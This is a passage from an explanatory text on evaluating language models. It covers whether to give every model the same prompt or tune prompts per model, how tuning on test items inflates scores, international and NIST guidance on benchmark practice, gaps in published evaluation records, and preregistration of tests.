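If every model gets the same prompt, the tester can't give one model a more carefully tuned prompt than another. This matters because developers profit from high scores and could otherwise choose prompts that raise their own. A shared prompt also lets another team repeat the comparison by copying a single text. It resembles ordinary use too, since people may type a plain instruction without knowing which model will answer. Liang and colleagues kept HELM's prompts plain to reflect such ordinary language.

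The case for tuning the prompt to each model is that a low score under a shared prompt may mean either that the model can't do the task or that the prompt doesn't suit it. Biderman and colleagues found that no single formulation of ARC-Challenge suited both Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. A company that builds a product on one model will normally adjust the prompt to it, so a tuned score is closer to the performance the company will get. In a safety test, a badly chosen prompt could lead testers to believe that a model can't do something dangerous when it can.

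Suppose two models get these accuracies under three prompts (the figures are invented):

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 74 |
| 2 | 79 | 70 |
| 3 | 78 | 84 |

If both models get prompt 1, model A leads by 6 points, but if each gets its best prompt, model B leads by 4. Model A is therefore the better choice for someone whose software always sends prompt 1, and model B is better for someone who can rewrite the prompt.

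Tuning prompts can make a comparison unfair because more effort raises a model's score. Suppose two equally good models have accuracies that vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a developer tries 50 prompts on its own model but only one on the rival's. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of the 50 will average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the developer's model an average lead of almost 7 points.

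A tester can avoid this by equalising effort instead of wording, giving each model the same number of candidate prompts, the same items to try them on and the same rule for picking the best one. A model that is more sensitive to prompts still gains more from such a search. With ten candidates each, a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across prompts gains about 9 points on average, while one with a standard deviation of 3 points gains less than 5. Only users who will do the same search benefit from that extra gain.

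### Same scoring, different prompts

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union have published a joint answer to this dispute through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed in November 2024 and formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In February 2026, the network released a list of practices its members agreed on, along with some open questions (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). Fuller guidance for independent testers followed in July.

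The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* treats the scoring of answers separately from the prompts and settings that produce them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, because otherwise a gap between two models may come from the marking. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Prompt and settings |
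|---|---|
| find out how well a particular prompt works | the same for every model |
| find out what a model is capable of | adjusted to bring out its best performance |
| predict how a model will do in a particular product | as close to real use as is practical |

This division works well when models write their answers, but less well when the tester compares label probabilities, because the choice between answer letters and the cloze formulation changes both the prompt and the scoring rule. A strict reading of the guidance would forbid the OLMES practice of keeping the better of the two scores, because that practice may score two models by different rules on the same test.

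Scoring every model the same way can still favour a model whose phrasing the grader reads more easily. Under the guidance, testers should check the grader for bias and, if it is an LLM judge, compare its verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample.

### Why tuning on the test items inflates the score

The best score among many prompts is partly luck, so choosing a prompt by its score on the test items and then reporting that score will usually overstate the model's accuracy.

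Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the tester runs each on the same 200 items. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be 5.3 points too high on average. But hard items tend to be hard under every prompt, so the errors are partly shared. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to 3.7 points. On new items, the winning prompt would score about 80 per cent.

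A reader can't detect this from the prompt alone. Silver (2026), in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, shows two prompts that ask GPT-4.1 to solve planning problems. One begins "You're an AI planner" and asks for step-by-step reasoning. The other tells the model to imagine it is narrating a story. Neither contains a solved problem, though the planner prompt shows the format of an answer. Silver had reworded the story prompt until the model solved eight of ten tasks, and the planner prompt until it solved only three.

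The example shows that a tuned prompt can look innocuous, but ten tasks are too few to show that the story prompt is better. If every prompt had a true success rate of 55 per cent, about one in ten would score eight or more by chance, and about one in ten would score three or fewer. A tester could find both kinds by trying a few dozen prompts.

The International Network calls tuning on the items used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, the adjustment of prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. It recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

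| Set | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | trying things out by hand and reading the answers |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | one final run after tuning has ended |

A prompt may still score best on the tuning items by luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to the evaluation items. A tester who rewords the prompt after seeing a disappointing final score loses this protection, because they are then tuning on the evaluation items.

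The split makes the final score less precise. Keeping only a quarter of the items for the final run doubles the margin of error, for example from 2.5 to 5 points on a test of 1,000 items. For GPQA-Diamond, a quarter would leave about 50 questions and a margin of 11 points, too wide for most comparisons. According to the guidance, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of items matters more. On AG News, for example, a tester can tune on a few hundred training items and keep the whole test split for the final run.

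Tuning the prompt also makes a score less strictly zero-shot. The final prompt contains no solved examples, but the tester needed labelled items to choose it. Someone who has only unlabelled text can't repeat that search and shouldn't expect to match the tuned score. A report should therefore give the number of labelled items used for tuning, even if none of them appears in the prompt.

The guidance also tells testers to use the exploratory set to check that a model's results roughly match published scores, in case a provider is running the model badly. Five items are too few for this. They would reveal a provider that returns empty answers, but a model whose accuracy had dropped from 80 to 60 per cent would still get at least four of the five right in a third of such checks.

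Silver also recommends benchmarks with hidden test items, which developers can't tune on directly. NIST started a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it starts with models that process images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and will later extend to language processing. Even with hidden items, developers who can submit as often as they like can still keep whichever prompt scores highest.

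### The NIST draft

The network's guidance builds on the American *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary, preliminary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems.

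The draft covers three stages. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarise what it asks for at each:

| Stage | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Define objectives and select benchmarks | state what the test should measure and how people will use the result; record whether the benchmark measures this directly or only stands in for it |
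| Implement and run the evaluation | design the protocol for comparability, realism and reasonable cost; optimise performance where the purpose calls for it; document the settings, track the runs and look for bugs |
| Analyse and report the results | give confidence intervals or standard errors; consider publishing item-level results and transcripts; limit claims to what the test supports |

The draft discusses prompt sensitivity and mentions sensitivity analyses, in which the tester changes a setting to see how much the score moves. It also acknowledges that a statistical analysis may leave out the effect of the prompt's format. A tester could therefore follow the draft's advice on uncertainty and still publish a margin of error that covers only the choice of items and the randomness of the answers. The mixed models of Keller and colleagues, which NIST published separately as AI 800-3, are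 one way to include the prompt's effect.

Researchers at Princeton University ask NIST to make repeated runs and reworded prompts a basic part of every protocol, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a balance between cost and precision. Their evidence is more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of reliability improved only slightly.

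These tests used agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, so the size of the effect may not apply to text classification, but the distinction between consistent and inconsistent errors does. If a classifier with 70 per cent accuracy mislabels the same items on every run, someone can study those items and repair the prompt, or send similar items to a person. If it mislabels different items each time, both remedies will work less well, though taking the most common of several answers may help.

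In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil society groups led by the National Fair Housing Alliance object to what the draft leaves out of its objectives. They ask for tests of discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment, with separate results for each legally protected group. An average score can't reveal such discrimination. If a model is right on 90 per cent of the texts written by a large group and 60 per cent of those by a group one-ninth its size, its overall accuracy is 87 per cent.

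The alliance had tested the draft on language models that recommend homes to buyers. Its staff read the raw outputs and found faulty prompt templates and invented facts that the automatic scoring had missed. They also warn that a company may withdraw the judge model, which would make later scores impossible to compare with earlier ones.

These two comments may not be typical, because NIST did not plan to publish the feedback. No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's publications and news included newer documents but not a final version, and the network's July guidance still linked to the draft. The centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its NIST page.

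### What published scores leave out

Current practice falls far short of either document. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a public database that combines test results, benchmark descriptions and model information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results from leaderboards, evaluation harnesses and contributors. They chose its fields by reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

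Each score can be traced to exactly what it measures. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A score on the full MATH test would cover a different set of problems, so the two are not directly comparable.

The database also attaches four kinds of information to the results:

| Signal | What it shows | What the database found |
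|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | whether basic settings for a rerun are present | at least one is missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Completeness | how many of 28 fields are filled in for a benchmark | the median is 10.7% |
| Provenance | whether the developer or someone else reported the score | 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark have scores from only one party |
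| Comparability | whether scores from different setups or sources diverge | 94 of 181 groups of scores from several organisations differ by more than the 5% threshold |

The token limit is missing for 95.6 per cent of the combinations and the temperature for 93.9 per cent. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from both developers and outsiders, developers reported none of the basic settings, while outsiders reported 16.6 per cent of them on average.

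The figure of 96.5 per cent is only a rough guide to how many scores other teams could reproduce. For ordinary benchmarks, the check for basic settings covers only the temperature and the token limit. A zero-shot score can therefore pass without its prompt template, which another team would need. But a score based on label probabilities can fail for lacking a temperature, even though temperature had no effect on the result. The database may also miss settings that appeared in a developer's technical report but never reached a leaderboard.

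Technical factors also partly explain the low median for completeness. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the source that supplies many of the fields. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained relies on developers to fill it in voluntarily, and it was empty for every benchmark.

The divergence between organisations is harder to dismiss, since it affects about half of the groups. But the threshold ignores sampling error, so chance may explain some of the differences on short tests. The 181 groups are also a small and unusual part of the data, because most scores have no second source. Reuel and colleagues do not grade or rank reporting. They only show the gaps, in a detailed version for researchers and a plain-language version for readers such as regulators.

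### Registering a test in advance

Even a complete record of the final run doesn't show what the tester tried before it. The database also had no links to preregistrations, which are dated plans that researchers file before they collect data, although it had a field for them. Medical regulators commonly require preregistration for clinical trials, and psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate.

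Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapt it to AI. They argue that developers have similar incentives to drug companies and can flatter a model by reporting only the benchmarks, comparisons or metrics on which it does well. Their protocol has six phases:

1. The testers define the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. They choose the test methods, justify the choice and specify the analysis.
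3. They write a project plan and register it in a repository that records the date.
4. They run a pilot, document any changes and collect the data.
5. They carry out the planned analysis, estimate the uncertainty and look into unusual results.
6. They draw conclusions, explain every departure from the plan and add the final report to the registration.

The plan can stay private or go only to selected reviewers. Testers may change it or add analyses, as long as they say so. For a zero-shot comparison, a useful plan would name the models, test items, candidate prompts and metric, and state how testers will choose among the prompts, score answers and handle unreadable ones. A reader could then see whether the testers had switched from macro-F1 to accuracy, or dropped two of ten templates, after seeing the scores.

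Registration is easier to evade in AI testing than in medicine. A clinical trial takes years, but a tester can run a public benchmark in an afternoon, keep the result secret and then register a plan that is sure to succeed. Carro and colleagues expect public registration to discourage this because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, but that works only if someone reviews it. The evidence they cite that registration reduces false positives comes from other sciences, so the benefit for AI tests is plausible but not yet measured. Even a private plan makes a team settle its choices before it knows which ones will help the model it favours.

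### The fields for a zero-shot classification score

The International Network asks testers to keep the full logs of a run, together with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompt templates and all settings for the model and the scoring. For a zero-shot classification score, the label words and the history of the prompt belong on the list as well. Aarab's score for Qwen3-8B on AG News, a macro-F1 of 0.85, shows what such a record looks like:

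| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned |
| Test items | the whole official test split, 7,600 items |
| Solved examples in the prompt | none |
| Prompt template | lists the options behind letters, asks for exactly one letter and ends with "Answer: The correct option is letter" |
| Label words | a short description of each class, taken from an earlier project |
| Tuning | none for individual models: all seven language models got the same template, and Aarab did not adapt the descriptions |
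| Scoring rule | the option letter with the highest probability as the next token |
| Calibration | none |
| Metric | macro-F1, averaged over four classes; accuracy is also 0.85 |
| Sampling error | about 0.8 points either way for accuracy, calculated from the number of items |

From these entries, a reader can tell that the score measures how well Qwen3-8B does with the shared prompt template, and that a better template might raise it. The reader can also tell that the score can't be compared directly with one from written answers or from a template that doesn't list the classes.

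To reproduce the score exactly, another team would need smaller details: the full text of the prompt with its spaces and line breaks, the order of the options, and whether the program looked up each letter with or without a space in front. It would also need to know whether the prompt was inside a chat template and whether Qwen3's optional reasoning mode was on, as well as the exact model release, the software that ran it and the numerical precision.

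A score from written answers needs a longer record, which should include the temperature, the token limit, the reasoning setting, the number of runs, the extraction rule, the share of unreadable answers and how the tester counted them. If a judge model marked the answers, the record should also include its version and prompt. For a model behind a paid service, it should name the provider and the date, since the same model can score very differently from one provider to another.

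The most useful addition is the output for every item. For the AG News score, this would be a table of 7,600 rows, each with the correct class and the probabilities of the four letters. Another team could use it to recalculate the metric, apply calibration or check whether the model favours the letter A, and would have to run the model only to test a different prompt.
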